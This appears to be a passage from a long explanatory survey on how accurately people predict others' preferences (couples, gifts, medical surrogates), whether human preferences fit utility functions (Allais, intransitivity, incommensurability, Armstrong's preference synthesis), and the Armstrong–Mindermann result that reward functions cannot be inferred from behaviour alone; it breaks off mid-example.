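Studies disagree on whether couples predict each other's preferences better the longer they have been together. In *Older but not wiser*, older couples, together for about 41 years on average, predicted 36.5% of the ratings, while younger couples, together for about two years, predicted 42.2%, but the older group contained only 20 couples. Scheibehenne, Mata and Richter (2018), in *Accuracy of Food Preference Predictions in Couples*, tested 2,854 people from a nationally representative German panel and found that accuracy rose with the length of the relationship. They also cite an analysis of 27 earlier studies that found no relationship between accuracy and time together.

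The larger German study deserves more weight, though its questions were about familiar foods such as honey, peanuts and licorice. After decades of shared breakfasts, a woman could easily know whether her husband likes honey without knowing what he would think of an unusual omelette.

People also find ordinary tastes easier to predict than unusual ones. Pollmann and Scheibehenne (2015), in *An information theory account of preference prediction accuracy*, found this pattern across several kinds of items, and the German study found it again for food. An observer can therefore have a good overall record while missing most of what makes a particular person different.

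### Projection

The most common explanation for these errors is projection, in which people use their own preferences to predict someone else's. The toddlers who handed over crackers when the experimenter wanted broccoli may have been projecting, and adults also project.

In *Older but not wiser*, couples gave identical ratings to 34.5% of the items. They correctly predicted each other's ratings for 57.4% of these items, but for only 31.2% of the items on which they differed. Older participants projected their own ratings onto their partners more than younger ones did. When their partner's rating differed from their own, older participants wrongly predicted their own rating 48% of the time, compared with 37% for younger participants.

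Projection still makes sense when people are alike. The couples' overall accuracy is an average of their accuracy on shared and unshared ratings:

0.345 × 57.4% + 0.655 × 31.2% ≈ 40.2%

If a couple predicted in the same way but agreed on 60% of the items, their accuracy would rise to about 47% without either of them understanding the other any better. In a 1987 study by Stephen Hoch, married couples were so alike that they would have predicted each other's opinions more accurately by always giving their own. The couples rating omelettes and kitchens would have done worse that way, with an accuracy of only 34.5%.

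Projection is especially hard to avoid when people like something themselves. *Can't find the perfect gift?* (2007) reports research by Andrew Gershoff and colleagues, who found that the more someone likes an item, the worse she predicts whether others will like it. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, surrogates could not entirely put their own wishes aside, even though they believed that they should follow their partner's.

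But projection is probably only part of the explanation. Lerouge and Warlop (2006), in *Why It Is So Hard to Predict Our Partner's Product Preferences*, gave people feedback about what someone else thought of particular products. People absorbed the feedback, and it changed how much they relied on their own tastes. Yet when they predicted a familiar person's attitudes, they fell back on older, less useful knowledge about that person. Lerouge and Warlop conclude that knowing someone well can therefore make predictions worse. For example, a woman who has long thought her husband hates gadgets may keep predicting that he will hate them after he has praised one.

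### Presents

Gifts let us measure in money how well people judge each other's preferences. Waldfogel (1993), in *The Deadweight Loss of Christmas*, asked Yale students to estimate what others had paid for their holiday presents and what the presents were worth to them, leaving out sentimental value. In January, 86 students were willing to pay an average of 66% of the estimated price for the presents if they didn't already have them. In March, 58 other students were willing to accept an average of 87% in cash instead of the presents. People usually ask more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so Waldfogel argues that the true figure lies in between.

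The March survey also recorded who gave each present. Recipients valued presents from friends at 99% of their price and those from romantic partners at 92%, though only 31 presents came from friends and 8 from partners. They valued presents from parents and siblings at about 86%, those from aunts and uncles at 64%, and those from grandparents at 63%.

Grandparents seem to have known that they were bad at choosing presents, since 42% of their gifts were cash or gift certificates, compared with 10% of parents' gifts. But only 14% of aunts' and uncles' gifts were cash or gift certificates, even though their other presents matched the recipients' preferences almost as badly as grandparents' did.

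These losses don't directly measure mistakes about preferences. An aunt may know which authors her niece enjoys and buy a novel the niece likes, while the niece would rather have spent the money on boots. The losses also leave out sentimental value. econlife (2019) describes an experiment in which two economists used an auction to value gifts, sentiment included, and found that giving added as much as 35% to a gift's value. If the niece likes a scarf partly because her grandmother chose it, the grandmother may have served her preferences better than the scarf's shop price suggests. The differences between givers are therefore more informative than the overall loss. They fit the idea that people choose better for those they know well, although sentiment could differ between givers too.

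### Imagining and asking

People often recommend putting yourself in someone else's shoes to understand them. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, tested this advice in 25 experiments. They first described some of the experiments to 336 people, and 68% expected the advice to improve accuracy, but following it did not consistently do so. In the experiments on other people's tastes and opinions, those who followed it were slightly less accurate on average.

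In the final experiment, one member of each of 104 couples predicted how the other would respond to 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Some predictors used whatever strategy they liked, some spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner, and others spent five minutes asking their partner for their opinions.

| What the predictor did first | Exact matches out of 20 | Matches the predictor expected |
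|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 4.90 | 12.60 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 3.95 | 13.48 |
| Asked about half the statements | 7.43 or 6.35, depending on the half | 14.45 or 13.53 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.60 | 14.80 |

Random guessing would give about 2.9 matches. The difference in matches between imagining and using any strategy could be due to chance, but imagining was significantly worse when Eyal and colleagues measured how far off the predictions were.

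Asking was clearly better than both, but people who asked about every statement still matched fewer than half the answers exactly, because they heard opinions in conversation and had to translate them into numbers.

Extra effort at simulation didn't help, which casts some doubt on the view that people understand others by simulating them. But the people who chose their own strategy may have been simulating anyway. Imagining harder also gives an observer no new facts, which Eyal and colleagues think she needs. She needs them most with strangers. In an earlier experiment, people given no special instructions predicted responses to 21 similar statements. They got 4.6 exactly right for their partners and 3.4 for strangers, when random guessing would give 3.

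The medical evidence is mixed on whether talking with patients helps surrogates predict their preferences. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study of 50 pairs, in which prior discussion was associated with a 29% increase in surrogates' accuracy, and a 1997 study of 60 pairs, in which surrogates did better after listening to the patient discuss her values. But the review by Shalowitz and colleagues found no significant benefit from prior discussion, and *I Wish I Knew* reports that such talks seem only to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know.

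The experiment with couples suggests a reason for this. Asking improved predictions only for the statements the couples had discussed, and Eyal and colleagues had used largely unrelated statements. A father might tell his daughter that he never wants to be a burden, but she may still not know whether he would accept a ventilator for two weeks.

### Differences between cultures

Observers from different countries may look for different kinds of explanation. In 1984, the psychologist Joan Miller compared how Americans and Indians explained everyday behaviour. Americans typically pointed to features of the person, while Indians gave more weight to circumstances.

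An observer who looks for personal traits might say Ana has a sweet tooth or a weak will. Someone who looks at the circumstances might point out that it is rude to refuse a colleague holding out a box. The first observer would expect Ana to take a doughnut from an unattended box too, but the second might not.

Miller's comparison weakens the argument from agreement. If observers in one office agree about Ana, part of the reason may be that they grew up with the same habits of explanation. But the comparison concerns how people explain behaviour, so it doesn't show which group is more accurate about preferences. Two observers could also explain Ana's behaviour differently and still agree that she would rather eat fewer doughnuts.

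### Is rough accuracy enough?

People predict each other's preferences better than chance, but they often do so by relying on what most people like or on what they like themselves. They are least accurate with strangers and unfamiliar choices. Yet they manage to share homes, run offices and cook for each other. One explanation is that ordinary cooperation needs only rough accuracy, because most mistakes do little harm and are easy to fix.

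For most purposes, counting only exact matches understates how well people predict each other's preferences. In the final experiment by Eyal and colleagues, predictors who used any strategy were off by about 1.5 points on average on a seven-point scale, which is often close enough to choose a film. If a host wrongly offers to call a taxi, the guest can say she would like to stay. The students in Waldfogel's March survey exchanged about 10% of the non-cash presents they received.

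However, if this defence is right, everyday life suggests that people get along by guessing and then correcting their guesses, which gives little support to the idea that they can read preferences accurately from behaviour alone. Correction also depends on somebody noticing the mistake. The person who guessed often won't, since people's confidence in the final experiment had almost no relationship to their accuracy. The other person may keep quiet. A grandmother whose grandson thanks her warmly for a jumper he dislikes, for example, will probably knit him another. Scheibehenne, Mata and Todd suggest that white lies are one reason why long relationships don't always make partners more accurate.

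The reply is weakest in the medical cases. An unconscious patient can't correct her surrogate, and if doctors withdraw life support because of a wrong prediction, nobody can undo it.

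## Do human preferences fit a utility function or any other formal object?

A daughter who wrongly predicts that her father would accept a ventilator may have misread him. But he may also have had no settled preference, or his preferences about different treatments may have been inconsistent. Representing his preferences with a utility function means assuming they were settled and consistent.

### Four axioms

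In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved exactly which preferences over gambles a utility function can represent. The preferences must be complete and transitive, like any ranking that numbers can represent, and must meet two further conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out all four conditions, or axioms. In the table, A ≿ B means a person considers A at least as good as B, A ∼ B means she is indifferent between them, and pA + (1 − p)B is a gamble that gives A with probability p and B otherwise.

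| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≿ B or B ≿ A | She can compare any two options. |
| Transitivity | If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C | Her ranking has no cycles. |
| Continuity | If A ≿ B ≿ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B for some p | Some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle option. |
| Independence | If A ≿ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C for any C and p | Adding the same chance of the same thing to both sides doesn't reverse her ranking. |

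Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that no probability of them is small enough to accept. Many people who say they would never risk their lives for $10 would cross the street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a tiny risk of death. Someone who refuses any chance of killing an innocent person does violate continuity, but she will find it hard to do anything, because many ordinary acts carry that chance.

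The independence axiom seems obvious. If a customer prefers coffee to juice, she should also prefer a coin toss between coffee and tea to a coin toss between juice and tea, because the two gambles differ only in what she gets if the coin lands heads.

According to the theorem, a person satisfies all four axioms if and only if some utility function u describes her as always preferring the gamble with the higher expected utility. The expected utility of a gamble is the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities:

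EU = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ)

This result is powerful because a few answers then determine many others. On a scale where tea is 0 and coffee is 1, the customer who was indifferent between juice and a 70% chance of coffee, with tea otherwise, gave juice a utility of 0.7. That number determines how she ranks every gamble on the three drinks. For example, she must prefer an even chance of coffee or juice, worth 0.85, to an 80% chance of coffee with tea otherwise, worth 0.8.

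The scale is arbitrary, like a temperature scale. If we multiply each utility by 10 and add 5, coffee gets 15, juice 12 and tea 5, and every prediction stays the same. So we can't use the numbers to compare people. Two customers could have identical utility functions even though one finds tea disgusting and the other finds it slightly dull.

The theorem also doesn't show that anybody has a utility function. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* explains that results of this kind apply to agents whose preferences are already rich and coherent enough. It takes experiments to find out whether people have such preferences.

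### Choosing in circles

Researchers have mostly tested the axioms one at a time, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory*. The tests matter most for axioms that a utility function requires, such as transitivity. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, then a utility function u would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible.

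The best-known argument that such a cycle is irrational is the "money pump". Suppose a diner prefers cherry pie to chocolate mousse, maple pie to cherry pie, and chocolate mousse to maple pie. She has the mousse, so she swaps it for the cherry pie and then swaps that for the maple pie. She will then pay a little to get the mousse back, which leaves her with the dessert she started with and less money.

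Armstrong uses the same desserts in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). He thinks a real diner would notice the cycle and stop trading. That protects her money, but which dessert she ends up eating depends on the order of the offers.

Amos Tversky reported in 1969 that people sometimes make intransitive choices. This is hard to establish because people often answer differently when they face the same choice twice, so a researcher has percentages rather than a firm ranking. A natural test is whether someone who picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also picks A over C at least half the time.

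However, a person can fail this test even if her preferences are transitive at every moment. Suppose her ranking changes with her mood, and she spends a third of her time in each of three moods:

| Ranking, best first | Picks A over B | Picks B over C | Picks A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B, C, A | No | Yes | No |
| C, A, B | Yes | No | No |
| Share of the time | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

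A person may usually pick A over B and B over C, yet usually pick C over A. The same cycle can appear when researchers combine the choices of three people who rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB. *Extracting preference relations from data* calls this the Condorcet paradox, a problem familiar from voting theory.

Michel Regenwetter and colleagues use a model that allows for changing moods. It assumes that a person always answers from some transitive ranking, but that the ranking may vary from one occasion to the next. For up to five options, her choices fit this model if and only if every three options satisfy

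P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The moody person just passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C only 60% of the time fails, because the total is 1.2. If she ranks B above A in only 10% of her moods and C above B in only 10%, she must rank A above C in at least 80%. She still passes the majority test. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, which applies these tests to AI language models, notes that passing one doesn't guarantee passing the other.

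The number of people who count as intransitive therefore depends on the test. *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* (Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter, 2015) criticised another team for identifying intransitive participants with an index that wasn't based on any model of how people choose, and reclassified the participants using both of the tests above. Regenwetter and colleagues have argued more generally that people violate transitivity less often than it seems, and *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* cites their work for the claim that violations are relatively scarce in both humans and animals.

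In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, people chose between five items, facing each of the ten possible pairs up to 15 times. Even the choices of patients with damage to part of the frontal lobe, who changed their minds a lot, fitted the model of varying transitive rankings.

These results support transitivity more than they support utility functions. The model represents a person by a set of rankings and the probability of each, so no single utility function describes her. The model is also easy to satisfy, since someone with no preferences who decided everything by tossing a coin would pass, with a total of 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5.

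### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais pointed out a more persistent problem with independence in the early 1950s. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets. You first choose between lotteries 1 and 2, then between lotteries 3 and 4.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
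| Lottery 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Lottery 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people choose lottery 2, because it seems foolish to risk getting nothing when they could have $2,400 for certain. They then choose lottery 3, because they will probably win nothing either way and might as well try for the larger prize.

No utility function allows both choices. Let u($0) be 0. Preferring lottery 2 to lottery 1 means that

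u($2,400) > 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.66 × u($2,400)

Subtracting 0.66 × u($2,400) from both sides leaves 0.34 × u($2,400) > 0.33 × u($2,500). But preferring lottery 3 to lottery 4 means the opposite, that 0.33 × u($2,500) > 0.34 × u($2,400). The two pairs differ only in the last column, where both lotteries in a pair give the same prize, and independence requires people to ignore that column.

Many of these people can give a reason for their choices that sounds sensible: losing hurts more when you have turned down a certain $2,400. The philosopher Lara Buchak changes the theory to allow the Allais choices. She adds a risk function, which represents how willing a person is to trade a chance of something good for a risk of something bad, and replaces independence with a weaker condition. Her theory still gives a definite rule for ranking gambles, but it needs two functions to describe a person,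 where von Neumann and Morgenstern needed one.

### Preferences that form when someone asks

In the Allais problem, people only choose between bets. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported "preference reversals" between choosing and pricing, in which people choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the bet they turned down.

In an invented example, a woman prefers a 90% chance of $10 to a 10% chance of $90, but asks $8 to sell the safer bet and $12 to sell the long shot. If these prices reflect what the bets are worth to her, she prefers the long shot to $10 in cash, and $10 in cash to the safer bet. Since she also prefers the safer bet to the long shot, her preferences form a cycle.

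People may partly construct their preferences when asked about them, using whatever considerations the question brings to mind. If so, perhaps neither of her answers reports a preference she already had. A question about price might make her think about the $90, while a choice between the bets might make her think about her chances of winning.

The philosopher Larry Temkin has defended intransitive preferences on similar grounds. A buyer may compare two cars mainly on speed, compare one of them with a third mainly on safety, and decide between the remaining pair on looks. Temkin sees no reason why the three verdicts should form a ranking. John Broome replies that how good a car is can't depend on which other car it is compared with.

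Construction could also explain why participants in the experiment with couples matched only 53% of their own earlier ratings, although carelessness could explain some of the mismatch too. But people don't construct every preference from scratch. They can say they prefer a holiday to a broken leg without thinking hard, and they will give the same answer however the question is phrased. The view is most plausible for unfamiliar options and close choices.

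Armstrong accepts that people may not yet have a preference about a new situation. He imagines a country that elects a dubious leader who starts to act like an authoritarian. Citizens believe that people should resist tyranny and that they should accept election results, but they have never had to decide which belief applies to a case like this. What they come to prefer may depend on which facts they hear first. Until then, there is no preference for a formal object to represent, and how a researcher asks about it helps determine the answer.

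### The lawyer and the clarinettist

People may also fail to rank two options even after thinking about them carefully. The philosopher Joseph Raz describes someone choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better than the other. The natural conclusion is that they are equally good, but there is a simple argument against it, which Ruth Chang calls the "small improvement argument". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives its steps, which for the two careers are as follows:

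1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
2. A legal career with slightly higher pay is better than the original legal career.
3. The better-paid legal career is still not better than the musical one.
4. The original careers are therefore not equally good, since any improvement would then have tipped the balance.

Philosophers call such options "incommensurable", though Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, warns that they have used the word for various loosely related ideas. Here it means that neither option is better and they aren't equally good. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* points out that we then can't rank the options by giving each a number. If the legal and musical careers got different numbers, the one with the higher number would count as better, and if they got the same number, they would count as equally good.

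The argument is about which career is better, but it also works for preferences, and choice theorists were discussing that version in the 1950s. If the argument succeeds, people violate completeness. If "preference" just means choice, people always satisfy completeness, because they always choose something in the end. But then a person who picks a career by tossing a coin prefers whichever one comes up.

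Some philosophers reply that one career is better, or that they are exactly equal, and we don't know which. This is plausible when the choice is hard because we don't know how the careers would turn out, but less plausible for preferences. A person could know everything about both careers and still feel no pull towards either, and it is hard to see what would make it true that she preferred one without knowing it.

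Broome and others attribute the difficulty to vagueness instead. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs won't settle the question. "Better than" may be vague in the same way. If so, the claim that the legal career is better is neither true nor false, whereas the small improvement argument assumes it is false. Broome has also argued that vagueness and incommensurability can't exist together, but critics have found many counterexamples to a principle his argument relies on.

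Chang thinks such options are comparable after all, in a fourth way that she calls being "on a par". She asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Neither seems more creative, and their fields were so different that it would be strange to call them exactly equal. But we can imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to someone obviously less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor, and Chang finds it implausible that one small step along the series could make comparison impossible. She concludes that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too.

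Only part of this dispute matters for formal representation. If the ranking exists but is unknown, a single utility function could still be correct. If the ranking is vague, or the careers are on a par or incomparable, a single function would be more precise than the person's preferences.

Raz gives another example, in which someone offers you a large sum of money to leave your spouse for a month and you are indignant. Raz thinks that part of being a good companion is refusing to treat companionship as something that can be exchanged for money. A representation that included an exchange rate between the two would get the relationship wrong, even if it correctly predicted that you would refuse.

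### Can a finer description save the utility function?

We can make almost any preferences satisfy the axioms by describing the outcomes in more detail. In the Allais choices, the $0 in lottery 1 comes with regret at having turned down $2,400, while the $0 in lottery 3 doesn't. If we describe the first as "$0 and regret" and the second as "$0", they are different outcomes and can have different utilities. Independence no longer applies, because lotteries 1 and 3 now differ outside the last column as well.

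Describing the options more finely also makes sense of Erna, the dinner guest who refuses the last apple in the basket but takes it when there is an orange too. It's rude to take the last piece of fruit but not to take one of two, so taking the apple is a different option in each case. The finer description is clearly an improvement here because it mentions something she cares about.

The method is too permissive because it can make any choices consistent. We could describe each of the diner's desserts by its alternative, so that chocolate mousse becomes "mousse when the alternative is maple pie" in one choice and "mousse when the alternative is cherry pie" in another. Her cycle would disappear because no option would appear in more than one comparison, but for the same reason her choices would tell us nothing about any choice she hadn't already made. The utility function was attractive because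 one answer about juice determined how the customer ranked every gamble on three drinks. If each new situation brings new outcomes with unknown utilities, we have to ask about every one separately.

Redescription also makes the axioms useless as a standard of consistency, because nobody could violate them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two responses. Some philosophers accept that the theory can't be violated and treat it as a way to organise what we know about a person's beliefs and desires. Others limit which differences may count. They might require a description to balance simplicity against how well it fits the person's other attitudes, or allow only differences a person could reasonably care about.

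With such a limit, Erna can count rudeness as part of the outcome, but the diner probably can't count the mere presence of a different pie. The axioms don't set this limit, so whoever builds the representation has to decide what it is reasonable for a person to care about. Armstrong and Mindermann think people must share this sort of normative assumption to interpret each other.

### Several utility functions at once

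Another approach keeps ordinary descriptions of the outcomes but gives up on a single utility function. Economists including Robert Aumann, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok have studied how to represent incomplete preferences. One method uses a set of utility functions. A person considers A at least as good as B only if every function in the set gives A at least as high an expected utility. When the functions disagree, she has no preference either way.

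Suppose Raz's chooser has two utility functions, one that gives more weight to security and one that gives more weight to artistic fulfilment. Teaching is a third possible career.

| Career | Security function | Fulfilment function |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 8 | 4 |
| Law, slightly improved | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Music | 4 | 8 |
| Teaching | 5 | 5 |

Both functions rank the improved legal career above the original, so she prefers it. They rank law and music differently, both before and after the improvement. The set therefore reproduces the pattern in the small improvement argument, which no single function could do. Someone who believes that her preferences are only vague can use the same table, treating each function as one acceptable way to make them precise.

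However, the set doesn't determine her choice when the functions disagree, so theorists have proposed several rules. One permits any option that no other option beats on every function. If we set aside the improved legal career, this rule permits law, music and teaching. A stricter rule from Isaac Levi permits only options that rank first on at least one function, so it excludes teaching. A cautious rule picks the option with the highest minimum score, which is teaching, because its lowest score is 5 while law and music each have a lowest score of 4.

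The cautious rule also depends on the scale of each column, which her preferences don't determine. We could multiply every number in the fulfilment column by 10 without changing any of her preferences, since the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. The lowest scores would then be 8 for law, 4 for music and 5 for teaching, and the rule would select law.

The philosopher Caspar Hare introduced a further puzzle about gambles. Suppose our chooser can enter one of two schemes that assign careers by coin toss. The first gives her the improved legal career on heads and, on tails, a similarly improved musical career worth 4.5 and 8.5 on the two functions. The second gives her the original musical career on heads and the original legal career on tails.

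The first scheme has an expected utility of 6.5 on both functions and the second has 6, so she should prefer the first. Yet if she takes it, however the coin lands, she won't prefer the career she gets to the one the second scheme would have given her. Hare concludes that she should still take the first scheme. This seems right, since each scheme gives her an even chance of law or music and the first improves both. But the puzzle shows that even a small gap in someone's preferences can make two reasonable principles conflict.

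A set of utility functions can represent someone who is undecided between options, but not someone whose preferences are inconsistent. If every function in the set ranks A above B and B above C, then every function ranks A above C, so the set can't represent a cycle. It can't represent the Allais choices either, because each function has to rank lotteries 1 and 2 the same way round as lotteries 3 and 4.

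### Armstrong's synthesis

In his 2019 research agenda, Armstrong also tries to deal with people whose preferences are inconsistent. He wants to build a utility function out of the small preferences a person has, rather than assume she already has a utility function.

He calls these pieces "partial preferences". For example, someone planning a trip to the cinema imagines it with and without a friend, and judges that it would be better with the friend. Her mental model contains the film, herself and the friend, but little else. Her judgement is clear within that model, but it reveals little about what she would want in other circumstances.

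Armstrong looks for preferences in people's mental models because people can lie about what they want and act against it. When they lie, he argues, they generally know that what they say differs from what they are thinking. He admits that locating preferences in mental models is an assumption. This approach also requires finding out what is going on in a person's head.

Armstrong proposes to work out what patterns of brain activity represent by checking which things in the world they predict. If a researcher thinks a pattern represents hunger, but it appears only when the person is having sex, the researcher is wrong. Armstrong considers this the most important part of the project, and he leaves most of it to neuroscience, or to an AI that could infer people's mental models indirectly. Since questions can create preferences as well as reveal them, he would rely on people's immediate reactions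 to short hypothetical questions that disturb their thinking as little as possible.

Armstrong next weighs the partial preferences and combines them. By default, he adds together a person's preferences about the world. He treats preferences about her own identity, such as wanting to believe only what is true, as more fragile, and combines them in a way that avoids losing too much of any one. Her "meta-preferences", which are preferences about her own preferences, can change the weights.

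Suppose Ana has a doughnut in front of her, and her wish to eat it has a weight of 3 while her wish to be healthy has a weight of 2. These weights favour eating the doughnut. But Ana also wishes she cared more about the long term. If this meta-preference doubles the weight of her health to 4, the weights favour declining. If it raises the weight by only 40%, to 2.8, they still favour eating the doughnut. Most of her friends would agree about what she wants without having any idea what the multiplier should be.

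Armstrong answers that the method needs only to be adequate, not ideal. He thinks that if it works, reasonable changes to the weights or the rules should never lead to disaster. This is reassuring in Ana's case, since little depends on one doughnut. It is harder to be confident about large decisions, because the project hopes to achieve this but has not yet shown that it can.

Armstrong says that human values are contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined, and that only the last of these is really hard to handle. As an example, he imagines people who have bred a race of humans that strongly want to be slaves but don't enjoy it. We normally object to slavery because slaves are forced into it, and we normally expect people to enjoy getting what they want. Neither holds in this case, so we can't get a clear verdict from our partial preferences. Armstrong would rather avoid futures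 in which our moral concepts stop working than trust any method to extend our preferences into them.

### Why insist on a utility function?

If people are so inconsistent, a utility function may be the wrong way to represent their preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that AI should be aligned with normative standards instead of preferences.

Armstrong wants to construct a utility function for people mainly because it would be stable. He doesn't claim that they already have one. He argues that other kinds of preferences tend to drift and to depend on accidents, such as which dessert someone offers first. He also thinks that people without a utility function lose value pointlessly, and that this will push them towards one as they gain more control over their own minds. He cites investment bankers, some of whom have trained themselves to maximise expected money within a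 certain range. He thinks it would be better to construct a good utility function deliberately than to end up with whichever one these pressures produce.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a clarinettist who can't rank music against law switches from a musical career to a legal one, and then to a musical career slightly worse than her first. Each switch seems permissible, but she ends up worse off than when she started.

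Yet she doesn't need a utility function to avoid this loss. Broome suggests that by choosing music over law, she has also rejected any worse legal career, so she should stick with music unless she is prepared to disown her earlier choice. Chang thinks that committing to one of two careers that are on a par can create a new reason to stay in it. Either way she avoids the loss, although she still has no ranking of the two careers apart from her earlier choice. The argument from lost value therefore supports some consistency over time, which is less than Armstrong wants.

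His interviewer, Lucas Perry, raised the related objection that a person might want her preferences to depend on the order in which she encounters things. Armstrong replied that a utility function can include this too if it assigns utilities to whole histories, and that almost any preferences can be represented this way, even ones that seem absurdly inconsistent. This is true, but it uses the same method that removed the diner's cycle. A function that treats each history as a new outcome can keep every detail of a person's preferences, but it loses the simplicity that made utility functions useful.

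Some wishes are also awkward to express as a ranking of outcomes. Someone who wants a household robot to accept correction cares about how the robot makes decisions, not only about the state of the house afterwards. An engineer could translate this wish into scores for possible states of the world, but could make a mistake at each step.

The stability that Armstrong wants also makes mistakes more serious. If Ana's friends misjudge how much she cares about her health, they can change their minds, whereas an AI with a fixed utility function would keep acting on the error. The error might also be hard to detect, because two research teams using different rules could construct different functions for Ana, and there would be no original function in her head to compare them with. They could ask her which one she recognises, but her answer might depend on which one they showed her first.

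## Why can preferences not be read off behaviour alone, when people seem to do it?

Suppose Ana does have a definite, consistent reward function. Her colleagues see only what she does, so to infer that function they must work backwards through her planner, the process that turns what she wants into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that her colleagues can't do this, however long they watch, unless they assume something about the planner.

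### Any reward function fits any behaviour

In the model, a planner p turns a reward function R into a policy p(R). Any function that does this counts as a planner, however odd. Every reward lies between −1 and 1. A pair (p, R) is "compatible" with a person's behaviour, described by the policy π, if p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann give the observer an unrealistic advantage by letting her know Ana's whole policy from the start. She knows what Ana would do in every office and every bakery, including those Ana will never visit. A state can include everything that has happened to Ana so far, so the policy covers how Ana changes with experience. The observer can therefore predict Ana perfectly and would learn nothing by watching her longer.

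The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that ignores its input and always returns π. With this planner, Ana would take the doughnut at work even if she cared only about collecting paperclips. Her behaviour rules out planners that could never produce it from any reward function, but it doesn't rule out any reward function.

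Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, the machine-learning task of inferring a reward function from behaviour, already knew of two milder ambiguities. One is that the scale of the reward numbers is arbitrary, which is harmless. The other is that two different reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal in one environment. An observer can tell such functions apart by watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. That doesn't work if the person may be irrational, because under either function, some planner will account for whatever she does in each new environment.

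Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which the two candidate reward functions are exact opposites. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, kings over tens. She loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, which is improbable, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and be relying on his confidence, which suggests that he will. According to *Poker example*, her call constrains her beliefs and preferences jointly, but neither separately.

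In real life we would watch Alice on other evenings, such as one when she already knew Bob's hand. We could then usually tell what she wanted, but only because we already assume a great deal about how people play, flirt and make mistakes.

### What could a wrong guess cost?

A machine that serves Ana might try to manage without knowing her reward function, by following a cautious policy that does tolerably well whatever she wants. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that caution of this sort can achieve only so much. They measured the cost of a policy by its regret, the reward it loses compared with the best policy available:

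Reg(π, R) = (value of the best policy for R) − (value of π), with both values measured by R

For any policy the machine follows, there is some reward function on which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

Suppose the machine decides just once whether to leave a doughnut on Ana's desk. In the worst case for a machine that always leaves one, she values the doughnut at −1 and its absence at 1, so the machine's regret is 2. A machine that never leaves one has the same regret if her values are reversed. If the machine tosses a coin, its expected reward is 0 when it could have had 1, so its regret is 1, and no other policy has a lower worst-case regret.

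The bound does not show how badly a typical guess would turn out. One reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper thought the bound had taken little work to carry over from Everitt's setting, in which an AI observes a corrupted version of its own reward. The reviewer considered the argument about simplicity the main contribution.

### Three absurd explanations

The planner in the proof is absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann ask what would justify dismissing it. They construct three "degenerate" pairs that each reproduce a person's behaviour exactly.

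| Pair | What Ana wants | How she plans |
|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | Nothing, since every action has reward 0 | She does the same things whatever she wants |
| (p_g, R_π) | Exactly what she does, which has reward 1, while everything else has reward 0 | She takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | Anything except what she does, which has reward −1, while everything else has reward 0 | She takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

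With each pair, Ana takes the doughnut at work and asks her flatmate to keep doughnuts out of the flat.

The minus signs follow a general recipe. For any planner p, the planner −p does with R what p would do with −R. Reversing both the planner and the reward function therefore changes nothing:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Even a sensible pairing of preferences and planner has an opposite that fits the behaviour equally well. If Ana wants to be healthy and sometimes gives in to temptation, her behaviour also fits the account that she wants to ruin her health and has a planner that pursues the opposite of what she wants.

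### A fourth hypothesis about Ana

In the earlier calculation, three explanations competed, and the one in which Ana prefers her health but is short-sighted at the office won with 79%. A partial reversal gives a fourth. Ana likes doughnuts, but plans against herself whenever she thinks ahead. With the box in front of her, she simply takes one. When she talks to her flatmate she is thinking ahead, so she asks for the opposite of what she wants. If the four explanations start out equally likely and the favoured option is again ahead by 2 units of utility, the results are:

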